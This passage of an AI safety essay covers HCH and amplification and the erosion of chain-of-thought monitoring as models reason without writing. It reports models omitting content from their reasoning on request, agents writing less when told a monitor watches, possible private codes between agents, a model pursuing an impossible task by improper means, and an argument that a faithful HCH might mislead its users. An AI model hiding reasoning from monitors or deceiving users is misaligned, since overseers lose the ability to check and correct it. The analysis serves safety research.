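The products fit part of Christiano's forecast, since they give their subagents tasks in ordinary language, along with files, web pages and command lines that people also use. His forecast about performance looks weaker, because the comparisons with equal budgets found little or no gain from dividing work. Moonshot's results also don't show how much end-to-end training contributes. Agent Swarm scored 78.4 on BrowseComp, compared with 74.9 for a single K2.5 agent that clears out its context as it goes, but this difference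 combines the effects of extra agents and of training.

### Reasoning that stays out of the text

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, became a safeguard largely by luck, because models happened to do better when they reasoned in words. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this safeguard might be fragile and advised developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

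By December 2026 the safeguard was weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from tests of new models before release. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), describes some of the decline as faster than anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

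*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and separately estimated the time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with a good deal of uncertainty. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028.

Ought's workers had 15 minutes each, so by these figures a model can now do the work of an entire node on some problems, and perhaps of a small tree, without writing anything down. If an eight-hour job consisted of such 40-minute blocks, the written record could shrink to 12 results.

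Christiano's argument partly allows for this. He expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, as models learned to answer them in one go, while harder tasks would still need visible steps. Products now take on jobs that would take a person a day or more, and most of these jobs probably still produce written steps. But each step can now involve more unwritten reasoning than before.

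Hidden thinking would be less of a problem in HCH itself. Nobody reads Hugh's mind, but the argument for trusting him rests on his being a careful person with a small task. That argument also applies to HCHᴾ to the extent that it predicts Hugh well. People can't assume that an agent trained on results thinks like Hugh, so they need to read its reasoning.

Messages between agents may remain a safeguard for longer than reasoning inside one agent, since a subagent can't act on thoughts that its parent never wrote down. Moonshot's fixed subagents probably help too. They don't learn along with the orchestrator, so the two can't easily develop a private code. Training both together would remove that obstacle. Readable messages can still be incomplete. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle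 to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being asked. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Developers also have reasons to make visible reasoning shorter. Moonshot tested a training method that, part of the time, rewards correct answers within a token budget. It cut the output of an earlier Kimi model by 25 to 30% with little effect on scores, and repeated checks and routine calculations became much rarer. Shorter reasoning can be easier to read, but it leaves out intermediate steps that a process-based supervisor would want to see.

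In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, called this kind of monitoring a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now". According to TNW (2026), reports circulated in September that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility to improve the model's abilities. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting".

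### Whether HCH itself would be safe

Some alignment researchers doubt that even a perfect HCH would be safe. They point out that a person is an agent with aims, so a tree of copies of that person is one too. If Hugh, the person being copied, were convinced that answering "42" to the next question would prevent a catastrophe, a faithful HCH would answer "42" even if the question was about the capital of France. It would also mislead its users whenever Hugh, given the same enormous resources, would decide that misleading them was for the best. Hugh's honesty in ordinary life is only limited evidence of what he would decide with those resources.

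One reply is that HCH only has to act as a research assistant that helps people design a better system later, so it can obediently answer even badly chosen questions. Its designers could pick a conscientious person and have them follow a rulebook, or replace that person with a research group that has its own procedures.

The critics answer that this undermines the original argument, which was that people could trust HCH because it imitates a human. An assistant that stays obedient where the human would not must be safe for some other reason. A rulebook helps only if the model keeps following it in situations it never met in training, including those where breaking the rules seems justified. Rejecting every answer that strays from the question would not change what Hugh wants, and he might look for a permitted answer that has the same effect as a rejected one.

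HCH might abandon its task because Hugh's values outweigh it. Outcome-trained agents seem prone to nearly the opposite failure. In AISI's impossible test, the model kept pursuing its task by means a careful person would have ruled out.

Another worry is that ordinary human tendencies could reinforce themselves in a large tree. In the extreme case, a persuasive "universal answer" spreads through every copy. A more likely case may be a habit of thought, such as a political conviction, that each copy slightly reinforces and restores whenever something disturbs it. Defenders suggest keeping HCH away from politics and other subjects on which people reason badly. But then HCH can't help with moral and political questions, which people may need to answer before they can use powerful AI well.

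In 2023, Christiano thought amplification was unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major conceptual progress, largely because of obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments containing a mistake that nobody can locate. Dividing such an argument among careful checkers doesn't help if every part looks fine. Christiano saw little indication that this was yet a practical problem for systems only modestly better than humans.
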